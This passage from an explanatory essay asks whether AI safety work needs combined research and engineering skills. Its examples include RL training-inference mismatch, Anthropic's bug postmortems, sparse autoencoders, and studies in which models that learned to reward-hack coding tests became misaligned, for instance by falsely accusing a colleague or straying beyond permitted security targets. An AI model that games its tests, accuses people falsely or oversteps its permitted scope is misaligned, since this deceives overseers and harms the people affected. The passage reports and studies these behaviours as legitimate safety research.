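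That organisation and the others also have something to gain. MATS trains researchers, and BlueDot's article ends by recommending BlueDot's course as a strong signal of motivation to employers. They probably know more employers than anyone else does, but they chose whom to interview and had reason to listen for needs that a training programme could meet. This doesn't make their findings wrong. The review also warned that many of the available sources were outdated or unreliable, and that posts about hiring often don't define "research".

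The interviews and surveys all record what employers say they want, which may differ from whom they hire. Job postings are a partial check, since a company has to commit to a description. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* analysed AI safety and security roles that 80,000 Hours listed between March 2023 and March 2026. Of 645 roles at large AI developers, 111 (17.2%) were tagged for both research and software engineering. That was nearly half of the 239 research roles, so employers often ask for the combination. However, the tags don't separate large-scale infrastructure from ordinary programming, and the most common tag at these companies was information security, on 48.7% of roles.

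### Rohin Shah on getting a safety measure into Gemini

Rohin Shah leads Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which expects its researchers to be fairly skilled engineers. Rob Wiblin interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast on 4 December 2025. Shah, speaking for himself and not for the company, said his team's needs had changed because of how the company builds Gemini, its main family of models.

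The company has to produce one set of parameters and run it on one serving system. The same model has to follow instructions, behave safely, produce output quickly and speak many languages, and Shah guessed there were "probably 100 such things". These requirements affect one another, so a change that makes the model safer can make it worse at something nobody had connected with safety.

Training examples that teach safer behaviour are relatively easy to add to post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model behaves. Sometimes, though, the model then gets worse at an unrelated task for no obvious reason, and the team can't use the examples. Shah would find a dataset fairly compelling if it solved a real problem, clearly improved a safety measurement, and didn't worsen three other measurements where one might expect harm.

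Other ideas fail because they slow down responses or take too much work to deploy. Checking the model's finished answer before showing it makes every user wait. A method that reads the model's internal workings and connects them to the software around the model needs the cooperation of many teams. A monitor that runs during inference and alerts someone is much easier to add. Filters outside the model are easier to update than the model itself, but they can't solve every problem. Each change takes a long time, so the company can make only a few safety improvements at once.

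Shah's team had plenty of ideas but found it harder to implement them. Over the previous year or two, it had come to need people who "just want to do the obvious thing and land it" more than people who want to find the ideal solution and write a paper about it. It therefore put more emphasis on software engineering relative to machine-learning research.

He did not say that research judgment had stopped mattering. Someone has to test whether the new measure works. That means building good evaluations and avoiding overfitting, which is adjusting the measure until it does well on those tests but nowhere else. This work draws on conceptual ability, research taste and machine-learning engineering.

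A little arithmetic shows why such testing is hard when there are a hundred constraints. Suppose a change is in fact harmless, and the team runs one test for each constraint. Suppose also that each test has a 5% chance of showing a decline through luck alone, and that the tests are independent of one another. Then:

expected number of false alarms = 100 × 0.05 = 5

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

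Deciding which of the five or so score declines to retest, and with how many more samples, takes research judgment, even though the person's job is implementation. An implementer who abandons a measure whenever any score drops would abandon almost everything, but dismissing every small drop as luck will sooner or later mean shipping a worse model.

Wiblin asked which roles were hardest to fill and which skills were hardest to find, but Shah mostly described what the team needed more of than before. Because he makes hiring decisions, his answer is good evidence of demand, but it doesn't show that implementers are scarce. He also said his team was hiring quite a bit less than Anthropic and OpenAI. By July 2026, the team was recruiting for several roles, and Farquhar and Shah wrote that they weren't looking for any one "type" of person.

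### One person or two

Shah wants implementers who also have research taste, which can seem to contradict the employers who told MATS that research and implementation are distinct jobs. He also has more ideas than he can use, while Teichman heard that companies want people who can both invent an agenda and carry it out.

Most of the disagreement disappears if exploratory and production work need different skills. Suppose a team finds a set of training examples that seems to stop a model from cheating on coding tasks. Finding them is exploratory work, and takes someone who can choose the question, set up a fair comparison and run many versions quickly, much like Teichman's Connector/Iterator. An engineer then adds the examples to a commercial model's training data. Before the change, the model attempted 1,000 test problems and cheated on 100. Afterwards it cheats on 50, but it also declines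 difficult problems and attempts only 500, so it still cheats on 10% of the problems it attempts. To catch this, the engineer needs enough research judgment to ask what else could have halved the number, but doesn't need to be able to invent a research agenda.

On this reading, the two jobs can be separate, as MATS found, and each can still require some of the other's skill. The interviews are too coarse to measure how much. A colleague can also provide part of the skill an employee lacks. When Shah spoke, Google DeepMind's security team was hiring engineers to work on AI control, meaning safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to get round them. Those engineers would not be on Shah's team but would work closely with it.

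Some exploratory research depends on large-scale training, such as the hypothetical experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model. The case for hybrid engineers should be clearest for this research, but the interviews don't cover it directly. Neither MATS report treats it as a separate category, and Shah was talking mainly about putting known measures into a product.

He did mention one vacancy on his own team, for an engineer to run tests of dangerous capabilities and write up the results. When Google DeepMind advertised for the same kind of work in risk assessment, it asked for people strong in both research and engineering. The job's output is test results, and whoever builds the test also has to know whether to believe them.

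## How system faults can distort research results

Measurements of a model also depend on the software that trains and runs it, so a fault in that software can look like a discovery about the model. This is the best technical reason for one person to have both engineering and research skills, because a researcher may not suspect the software and an engineer may not know which results should look strange. Even an operation as basic as addition can cause problems.

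### Why the same prompt can get different answers

Computers store most of the numbers in a language model in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. The order of an addition can then change its result. With three significant digits:

(1,000 + 4) + 4 → 1,000 + 4 → 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) → 1,000 + 8 → 1,010

The exact sum is 1,008. In the first line, rounding removes each 4, while in the second, the two 4s together are just large enough to affect the result. A large model does billions of additions for every token it produces.

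Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always get the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, rejects the common explanation that this happens because the GPU's many cores finish their work in an unpredictable order. The calculations that generate text don't depend on which core finishes first, and repeating one on the same data gives exactly the same numbers.

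A server processes requests in groups called batches, and the size of a batch depends on how many other people are using the server. When there are many requests, each core can add up all the numbers for one of them. When there are few, the software splits a single sum among several cores so that none sits idle, then adds the partial sums. Traffic therefore affects the order of addition, which affects the rounding.

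Rounding differences rarely matter unless two tokens are almost equally probable. Then they can determine which token the model picks, and the rest of the answer may differ too. Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, with 992 giving "Queens, New York" and eight giving "New York City". The company then rewrote the calculations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. The rewritten calculations are slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26.

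For many safety experiments, this variation is noise that a hundred repetitions of a test will average out. It can mislead a researcher who assumes that temperature zero guarantees the same output every time and so runs each prompt only once. If an answer changes from honest to dishonest after the researcher deletes a sentence from the prompt, the deletion may not be the cause. Running the original prompt another twenty times would show how often the answer changes without any edit.

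### Two programs that disagree about one model

In reinforcement learning (RL), rounding differences affect what the model learns. One program, the sampler, generates the rollouts, and another, the trainer, uses them to update the model. The two programs are optimised for different jobs, so they do the same calculations in different ways. Even with identical parameters, they give the same token slightly different probabilities, which researchers call training-inference mismatch. The mathematics of RL assumes that the rollouts come from the model being trained, but in effect they come from a slightly different one.

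The importance ratio measures the difference for a given text:

importance ratio = trainer's probability of the text ÷ sampler's probability of the text

A text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small differences multiply. It is easier to work with logarithms, which add. Suppose the trainer's log-probability is higher than the sampler's by 0.001 for every token of a 5,000-token attempt:

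total gap = 5,000 × 0.001 = 5

importance ratio = e⁵ ≈ 148

A difference of 0.1% per token, always in the same direction, compounds to a factor of 148 over 5,000 tokens. If the differences were equally likely to go either way, they would mostly cancel, and the typical total difference in log-probability would be about 0.001 × √5,000 ≈ 0.07, a ratio of only 1.07. But real differences lean one way. The sampler more often picks tokens to which it gives slightly more probability than the trainer does, so the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's is below 1 for most attempts. Since the ratios must average 1 over all the texts the sampler could produce, a few of them must be very large.

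The usual statistical correction multiplies each attempt's effect on training by its importance ratio. This makes the update right on average but lets a few attempts dominate. In the experiment on flawed rewards, a cheating attempt had an advantage of 0.75. With a ratio of 148, it would count as 111 and outweigh the rest of its group. Most software therefore limits the ratio. If the limit is 3, some methods cap the ratio at 3, so the attempt counts as 2.25, and others drop the attempt. Both methods bring back some of the original error.

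Leaving the mismatch uncorrected can be worse. When Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics without a correction, the reward collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when the company either used importance weighting or made the sampler and trainer match bit for bit.

### Correcting the statistics or the arithmetic

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, tried to remove most of the mismatch at its source. Most developers train models in BF16, a 16-bit number format that covers a very wide range but keeps few digits, so the next number it can store after 1 is about 1.0078. The older FP16 format has a much smaller range but is eight times as precise, so its next number after 1 is about 1.00098. Measured over whole answers, the mismatch was about 24 times smaller with FP16.

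To compare training methods, the researchers needed a test where failure would suggest a fault in the method rather than problems that were too hard. They had a 1.5-billion-parameter model attempt each problem in a mathematics collection 40 times and kept the 1,460 problems that it solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A model trained with a sound method should eventually solve nearly all of these, so they suggested a pass mark of about 95%. They also ran the comparison in two software frameworks, VeRL and Oat, in case a result was specific to one of them. They found and fixed a bug in VeRL's implementation of one algorithm.

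| Training method | Format | Best accuracy on the training problems | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without correction | BF16 | 73% in VeRL, 84% in Oat | Collapsed |
| GRPO with the ratio capped for each token | BF16 | 82% in VeRL, 88% in Oat | Lasted a little longer, then collapsed |
| GRPO that drops attempts with a high ratio | BF16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Basic policy gradient with importance weighting | FP16 | 99% | Stable and fast |

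When Qi and colleagues ran all the algorithms in FP16, the differences between them almost vanished. Some comparisons of RL algorithms in BF16 may therefore have measured how well each one tolerates rounding. A researcher who saw only the first row might instead conclude that the model couldn't learn the remaining problems, or that GRPO is a poor algorithm.

The statistical correction compensates for the mismatch without removing it. In the GRPO versions it needs an extra forward pass, which Qi and colleagues estimate adds about 25% to the compute used in training. It also fits the model to the trainer's arithmetic, although users and evaluators will run the model on inference software. That may be why the one stable BF16 method scored 34% on a competition mathematics test, compared with 39% for FP16. Switching to FP16 takes a few lines of code and didn't slow training.

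But FP16 can't store numbers much above 65,000, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge that this could cause engineering problems in extremely large models. They tested ordinary models of up to 14 billion parameters and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its many sub-networks for each token. A team training all the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model would have to test whether these problems occur at that size.

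### What experiments in 2026 added

Changing the number format reduces the mismatch but doesn't eliminate it. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes VeXact, a sampler whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly. Comparing a run that uses VeXact with one that uses a standard sampler isolates the effect of the mismatch, because nothing else differs between them. On a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, the standard run improved at first, but after step 280 its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its score on separate test problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and a test score of 0.534.

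The failure can also be hard to detect. In one GRPO run on a smaller model, the training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, while KL divergence, a common measure of how far the model has moved, stayed close to its value in the healthy run. Engineers relying on KL divergence to flag problems would have had no warning. A safety researcher who saw a capable model getting steadily worse while the monitors looked normal might even suspect sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The same study calls the mismatch an "infrastructure-level confounder", since reward hacking and badly chosen settings can also cause a collapse.

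It is more favourable to statistical corrections than Qi and colleagues are. One combination of corrections, which capped the ratio for individual tokens and discarded whole attempts with too much mismatch, came close to the exact run. The experimenters could identify the best combination because they had an exact run for comparison. Most teams don't have one and would have to choose their limits largely by trial and error.

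Such a correction could also distort the experiment on flawed rewards, much as dropping slow rollouts would. The software adds up the mismatch over all the tokens in an attempt and discards the attempt if the total is too high. Suppose each token adds 0.0005 and the limit is 2. The software would then discard every attempt longer than 4,000 tokens but keep a 50-token cheat, which adds up to only 0.025. In the baseline, only honest solutions earn a reward, and many of those are long. The baseline model would therefore learn from few of its successes and change very little, while the cheating model would learn from nearly all of its successes. If the cheating model then turned out to be more dishonest, part of the difference could be because it had effectively trained more.

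Two later papers show that the right correction depends on the model and on the cause of the mismatch. Mixture-of-experts models are especially vulnerable, because a tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different sub-network. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that this greatly increases the number of extreme disagreements. They also found that a fixed cap on the ratio falls unevenly. If p is the trainer's probability for the chosen token and d is the factor by which the two programs disagree about its odds, then:

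ratio = p + (1 − p) × d

With d = 3, a token has a ratio of 1.02 if the trainer gives it a probability of 99%, and 2.8 if the trainer gives it 10%. A cap of 2 would reduce only the second ratio, even though the programs differ by the same amount on both tokens. The cap would therefore act mostly on unlikely tokens. Early in the experiment on flawed rewards, when cheating is still rare, these probably include the token that begins a cheat. Yu and colleagues made the cap depend on the token's probability, and their method had the best average score on five mathematics benchmarks for all three models they tested.

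Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separated rounding from the other cause of mismatch, the out-of-date rollouts that asynchronous RL produces. The error from rounding stays about the same size throughout training. The error from old parameters grows, because each biased update moves the trainer further from the sampler and makes the next update more biased. They trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on number puzzles for 40 steps, which raised its accuracy from 8.2% to 46.5% when there was no deliberate mismatch. Then they introduced each cause separately:

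| Correction | Accuracy with a low-precision sampler | Accuracy with an out-of-date sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Importance ratio, capped | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Score centering subtracts the part of an update that would remain if every possible token were equally good. It fully solved the rounding problem but did poorly with old parameters. FP16 has the same limitation, because finer arithmetic can't update an old copy of the model.

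Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics and number puzzles, often with small models. The experiments tested whether training works, and none measured honesty or any other safety property. They show that system faults can ruin a training run or change how methods compare, but they don't show how often such faults have produced a false result in safety research.

### Three bugs at Anthropic

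System faults can also affect a finished model. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three overlapping bugs:

- A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August with about 0.8% of requests. A routine change in how the company distributed traffic raised this to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August.
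- A wrong setting on one type of processor occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and some code contained obvious errors.
- A fault in a compiler, the software that translates a program into machine instructions, sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration.

The compiler fault came from the same kind of arithmetic as the mismatch in RL. The model computed probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits, so different parts of the program could rank different tokens as the most probable. In December 2024 engineers had added a workaround for a related problem. They removed it in August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause, and exposed a deeper bug. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug's behaviour could change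 when engineers turned on debugging tools.

Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading many of the conversations that had gone wrong. The company now runs quality tests continuously on the systems customers use. It also replaced the fast, approximate method of selecting tokens with an exact one, even though the exact method is slightly less efficient.

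These bugs affected a commercial service, and Anthropic did not report that they had spoiled any research, but they could have. The routing was "sticky", so a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there. Someone who tested Sonnet 4 on long, multi-step tasks on 31 August and repeated the tests two weeks later might have seen an improvement and credited it to a better prompt.

Outside researchers can't inspect the servers, and some of the effects they measure are deliberate. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, discusses independent tests in which Claude Fable 5 passed 22.0% of tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%. The system under test included Anthropic's safeguards, which the company can adjust at any time, so the two-point gap may be weak evidence about the models themselves.

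### Checks before believing the result

Suppose the team's experiment on flawed rewards seems to have worked, and the model that learned to cheat on coding tasks now makes false statements to customers about refunds. The checks below would help the team tell whether training made the model dishonest or the pipeline was broken. Li and colleagues list several of the faults in the first three rows.

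| Check | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Have the sampler and trainer score the same texts, and record the largest gap as well as the average | Rare, extreme disagreements that an average hides |
| Give the trainer the sampler's exact tokens and the probabilities that it really drew from | Text that the trainer splits into different tokens, or probabilities that the sampler reports wrongly |
| Record which version of the model produced each rollout, and count discarded rollouts separately for honest and cheating attempts | Out-of-date rollouts, or a filter that changes what the model learns from |
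| Train on problems that the model already solves some of the time, with tests that it can't cheat | A system that fails to teach what the model could learn |
| Repeat a short run with exact or finer arithmetic | An effect that depends on rounding |
| Run the baseline on the same software, and check that it has changed by a similar amount | Effects of RL in general, or unequal amounts of effective training |
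| Test all the models in one session in random order, and test one of them twice | Server faults that happen to coincide with one model's tests |
| Put a model known to be honest and one known to be dishonest through the same evaluation | A test or judge that can't tell them apart |
| Read some transcripts, and ask the model neutral questions about the refund policy | Garbled or truncated text, or a damaged model that no longer knows the answer |

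The last check is to ask the model directly what the refund policy is, which is quick and can overturn the result. Suppose the model gives customers the wrong refund period in 40 of 100 conversations. If it answers the direct question correctly 98 times out of 100, it can recall the policy but misstates it to customers, which looks like dishonesty. If it answers correctly only 60 times, it may just be failing to recall the policy, which would account for all the errors.

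The baseline removes the influence of any fault that affects both models equally, but it doesn't remove the influence of one that depends on the length of an attempt, because such a fault affects cheating and honest models differently. Repeating the run with exact arithmetic addresses this more directly, but it is slower and may be too expensive at full size. A team could try this on a smaller model first, then decide whether the larger one needs it.

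### Would a checklist or a colleague be enough?

One could object that these checks are simple enough to list in a table, so a good engineer could build them into the training software, a good researcher could insist on them, and nobody would need to be strong in both areas. Part of the Anthropic case supports this objection. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests, the small automatic tests that programmers routinely write for each part of a program. If Hearn is right, routine testing might have caught at least one of the bugs.

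AI agents strengthen the objection. *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (Lebar, 2026) describes how a compiler engineer used them to search for faults far below the level at which any researcher works. In three days the agents found 40 programs that NVIDIA's compiler translated incorrectly, and after another week they had found about 80. Agents that read the source code of LLVM, a widely used open compiler, reported bugs in one part of it at almost two a minute. Some of the reports were false alarms, and the search of LLVM cost more than $10,000 in a few hours, but few hybrid engineers would ever have looked for bugs there.

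A checklist, however, covers only the faults somebody has already thought of. Anthropic had another series of problems in spring 2026, this time in its coding product. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change that should have cleared the model's old reasoning once, after an hour without activity. A bug made the software clear it again on every turn for the rest of the session, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, tests of the whole system and use by Anthropic's own staff. After users complained, Anthropic still took more than a week to find the cause. A researcher studying model behavior in long conversations could easily have reported the forgetfulness as a property of the model.

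This case also shows how quickly AI code-review tools are improving. When Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code and the code around it, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. But the company already knew the code contained a bug, which made the test easier than a normal review.

None of this proves that a hybrid engineer would have done better. Anthropic recruits people with both skills, and it still took 30 days to correct the routing error of August 2025. Having both skills may help more with suspecting a result than with finding the fault afterwards. For example, when the filter discarded honest attempts, every check on the sampler could pass while the comparison was still unfair. To notice the problem, someone has to know that the filter adds up mismatch over the length of an attempt and that cheating attempts are short.

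The engineer and the researcher can each know part of this, and one sentence at a daily meeting would be enough to reveal the problem. But the engineer has to realise that the length of an attempt matters to the experiment, or the researcher has to ask what the filter discards.

A fairly simple way to test this directly would be to plant a dozen faults in a working RL pipeline, give copies to hybrid engineers working alone and to pairs of specialists with a checklist, and count the false findings each group reports. The published work on training-inference mismatch compares algorithms and number formats, but it doesn't compare these two groups.

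## Three safety projects that needed both skills

Until someone runs such a test, the best evidence comes from safety projects whose teams described how they built them. Three of these dealt with reading a commercial model's activations, the side effects of cheating during training, and catching misuse while a model serves users. This section covers them because both skills mattered in each, so they can show how the skills depend on each other, but not how often safety work needs both.

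### Sparse autoencoders on a commercial model

A model's answers don't reliably show how it reached them, so interpretability researchers try to read its activations directly. These numbers are hard to interpret because each one usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts. A common hypothesis is that a model represents each concept as a direction, a particular pattern across all the numbers, and that it has far more directions than numbers.

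A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to recover those directions. It represents each activation as a long list of "features", nearly all of them zero for any given token, and rebuilds the original activation from the few that aren't. In 2023 Anthropic showed that this worked on a one-layer toy model, but nobody knew whether it would work on a model that people used. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues tried it on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model.

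Each feature has an encoder vector, which detects it, and a decoder vector, which rebuilds its part of the activation:

strength of a feature = encoder vector · activation + bias, or zero if that is negative

rebuilt activation = constant + sum over all features of (strength × decoder vector)

training loss = squared error of the rebuilt activation + 5 × sum over all features of (strength × length of decoder vector)

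The first part of the loss rewards accuracy. The second penalizes every active feature, so the network learns to use few of them. This penalty multiplies each feature's strength by the length of its decoder vector. Otherwise, the network could make every strength 100 times smaller and every decoder vector 100 times longer, which would rebuild exactly the same activation with a hundredth of the penalty.

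The mathematics is fairly simple, but the quantities are not. Anthropic hasn't published the width of Sonnet's activations, so suppose it is 8,192 numbers of two bytes each:

one token = 8,192 × 2 bytes = 16,384 bytes

one billion tokens = 16.4 terabytes

The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, each with two vectors as wide as the activation:

34 million × 8,192 × 2 = about 557 billion parameters

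At this width, the tool for reading the model would be eight times the size of the 70-billion-parameter model in the hypothetical experiment. Training it at 16 bytes per parameter would take 8.9 terabytes of memory, which would require at least 112 H100s.

The team therefore had to split the autoencoder across processors. With 112 processors, each could hold about 300,000 features, calculate their strengths and build its share of the activation. The processors would then add up their shares, exchanging 8,192 numbers per token instead of 34 million. According to Strad, a recent graduate who summarised a recorded discussion among the Anthropic researchers, each of their earlier autoencoders had fitted on a single GPU, and dividing up the parameters was one of many engineering problems with the larger ones.

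Another problem was shuffling the activations. Neighbouring tokens in a document tend to have similar activations, so a network trained on them in order learns about one document at a time. Shuffling a file that fits in memory is easy. For 16.4 terabytes, a standard method is to send each activation at random to one of 200 files of 82 gigabytes each, then load and shuffle the files one by one. A petabyte would need about 12,000 files of that size, and writing tiny pieces to 12,000 files at once is slow. The Anthropic team was working with petabytes, according to Strad, and shuffling delayed its experiments more and more until a redesign was worth the time.

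Deciding when to redesign the shuffle took both engineering skill and research judgment. The team regularly had to choose between writing code quickly to get one result and writing it carefully to save time later. An engineer can estimate how long a better shuffle would take to write, but whether it would save time overall depends on how many more similar experiments the team will want to run, which is a research question.

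### Choices that affected both cost and meaning

Templeton and colleagues took activations from the residual stream in the middle of the model. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output. This took less compute than using activations from inside a layer, because the residual stream is narrower. It also helped with a research problem, which is that a model can spread one feature over several layers. The residual stream includes the parts from all the earlier layers but not those that later layers add, so the choice only partly solved the problem.

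They also had to divide a fixed amount of computation between more features and longer training, since the computation needed rises with the product of the two. They did many small training runs, found how the best split changed with the amount of computation available, and extrapolated to the large run. This works only if a lower loss means a better autoencoder. The team found that low-loss autoencoders tended to have interpretable features, but it had no direct measure of an autoencoder's quality.

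In one failed experiment, the team tried a different penalty on active features. The team's standard measures improved, but the features became harder to interpret, and the team couldn't explain why. An engineer whose job was to improve the measures would have adopted the new penalty, so someone had to look at the features to see that it should be rejected.

The largest autoencoder also wasted much of its capacity. The team called a feature dead if it never became active in a sample of ten million tokens:

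| Features | Share dead | Features still in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

The third size had eight times as many parameters as the second but only 4.3 times as many features in use. Some "dead" features may just be rare, because a feature that fires on average once in ten million tokens has a 37% chance of not appearing in the sample. Even so, much of the memory on those 112 processors would have held features that did nothing.

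The method worked on the commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for a token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations. Some features responded to the same concept in different languages, and in images, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. Others responded to deception, power-seeking or security flaws in code. When the researchers raised or lowered the activation of such a feature, the model's behaviour often changed to match.

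The researchers warned readers not to make too much of this. An active deception feature doesn't show that the model is lying, because the model may just be reading about a lie. They also thought they had found only a small fraction of Sonnet's features, and that finding all of them, in every layer, would take more computing power than training Sonnet did.

The team compared the autoencoder's features with a method that takes less compute, which builds a simple direction for each concept from one or two examples. They tested seven concepts for which changing a feature had successfully changed the model's behaviour. The simple direction worked as well as the feature for two concepts and failed to give useful control for the other five. The test favoured the autoencoder because all seven concepts were already successes for it, and Templeton and colleagues expected simple directions to do better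 with more examples.

### From features to circuits, and to a trillion parameters

*Circuit Tracing* (2025), also from Anthropic, describes a way to trace how a model gets from one concept to the next, whereas an autoencoder only lists the concepts present at one point in the model. The researchers trained a more readable component, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the parts of the model that process each token separately. They then replaced those parts with the transcoder and graphed which features influenced which. They tested this on an 18-layer model.

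A transcoder feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones, so the transcoder handles features that span several layers more directly. This also makes it larger, since with 18 layers and features spread evenly among them, each feature needs an average of 9.5 decoder vectors, while the autoencoder needed one. The original method left out what determines which earlier tokens the model draws on. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added this. People outside Anthropic can now make such graphs for popular open models with a free library, which Anthropic announced in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

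Model size is still an engineering problem. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes collecting activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire wanted one layer's activations for three billion tokens, which would take 347 days at 100 tokens per second, a rate it gives for a naive approach. It instead modified SGLang, an open program for running large models quickly, and reached 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight GPUs. Ten such machines could finish in six hours, and the result filled about 33 terabytes after compression.

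Goodfire saved a good deal of work by considering what the autoencoder needed. A model can process existing text in parallel but has to generate new text one token at a time. The autoencoder could learn from activations on existing text, so Goodfire collected them only while the model was processing that text and didn't support an optimisation that mainly speeds up generation. It also collected them at a point in the model where the eight GPUs had already combined their partial results, so it never had to assemble an activation from pieces.

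Keeping track of the text was harder. To stay fast, SGLang joins tokens from unrelated documents into one sequence and cuts long documents into chunks. Goodfire's software had to record which document and position each activation came from, then sort the activations accordingly before saving them. A mistake here could be hard to notice because autoencoder training uses only the activations, so it would run normally and reach a normal loss. But researchers interpret a feature by reading the passages where it is most active. With the wrong passages, they might conclude that the features of very large models don't mean anything.

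Goodfire trained an autoencoder on these activations and used its features to change the model's reasoning while it ran. The company doesn't report how reliably this worked, so the post is better evidence about the engineering than about what interpretability can do in models of this size.

### Cheating in a company's own training environments

The second project studied whether learning to cheat during RL leads to emergent misalignment, which is much the same question as in the invented experiment. Emergent misalignment is bad behaviour that spreads from the narrow task on which a model learned it to unrelated tasks.

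In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They reported that models that learned to cheat in Anthropic's own coding environments did become misaligned on unrelated tests. Golechha and colleagues, who repeated the study with open models at the UK AI Security Institute, describe its design. Anthropic used environments with three known flaws, each of which let a program register as correct without solving the problem. The model could learn about the flaws in two ways:

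- In the prompted version, the instructions for each task described them.
- In the document version, the model first trained on invented articles, blog posts and papers that described them, and the task instructions didn't mention them.

RL on coding tasks followed, and then six tests for misalignment that had nothing to do with passing a coding test.

The comparisons separate several possible causes. Training on thousands of documents about cheating could by itself make a model more misaligned, so Anthropic tested the model after this training and before RL, and found no increase in misalignment. The main set of documents neither stressed nor played down a link between cheating and misalignment, because a model trained on text that calls cheats evil might just imitate the evil character described. Anthropic also varied how much ordinary text it mixed in with the documents, which helps show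 whether the effect depends on an unnaturally high concentration of them.

Using production environments made the result more relevant. If researchers build a task that is easy to cheat on, train a model to cheat and find that it has changed, a critic can object that no company would train a model that way. That objection is weaker when the flaw is in an environment that a company uses for its commercial models. Golechha and colleagues likewise considered the set-up plausible because it changes normal training very little, and because text about reward hacking could easily end up in a model's training data, if it hasn't already.

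This version of the experiment required access to those environments and to the systems that run them at full size. It also required the judgment to leave the flaws in, ask what else the model had learned from them, and measure the model between the stages of training. An engineer whose task was to produce a good coding model would have repaired the flaws, as is usual.

### What changed outside Anthropic

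The replication shows how much the answer can depend on these choices. Golechha and colleagues didn't know the details of Anthropic's later training stages or environments and had no access to Claude's parameters. They used four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, about 70,000 invented documents, and a public set of programming problems to which they added the same kinds of flaw.

The results of their document version differed from Anthropic's in two ways. Only the two Olmo models learned to cheat, so the main question did not apply to the two GPT-OSS models. In Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, the documents alone also raised misalignment before any RL. Without a test before RL, a researcher would have attributed all of the later misalignment to learning to cheat.

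The misalignment was also concentrated in one test, in which the model can falsely accuse a colleague. The last column below removes that test from the average:

| Model and run | Average misalignment, six tests | False-accusation test | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 2.4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 4.2% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 2.5% |
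| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 3.8% |

Averaged over all six tests, the first run looks more than twice as misaligned as the last, but on five of them it looks less misaligned. Reporting only the average could therefore rank the models in the wrong order for most purposes. Golechha and colleagues also corrected the judging criteria, which had sometimes counted gibberish or a misread question as misalignment. Small open models produce more of both than Claude does, so an exact copy of Anthropic's test would have measured something different.

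Their models, environments and training methods all differed from Anthropic's, so their uneven results don't refute Anthropic's. But the results show that someone outside the company can build the whole pipeline and still not know which of those differences matters.

The practical lesson of this work is that repairing training environments may be a safety measure. In a later assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that biased reasoning had decreased over time across its production models. It could not identify a single root cause of the improvement but suspected that updated training environments were responsible. Its pre-release tests had not revealed how severe the misalignment was. It has since added tests aimed at these behaviours, including a misconfigured security exercise that the model can complete only by going outside the permitted targets. Whoever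 builds that test has to make the environment behave realistically and ensure that no honest solution exists, because a model that found one would pass for the wrong reason.

### A monitor that reuses the model's own work

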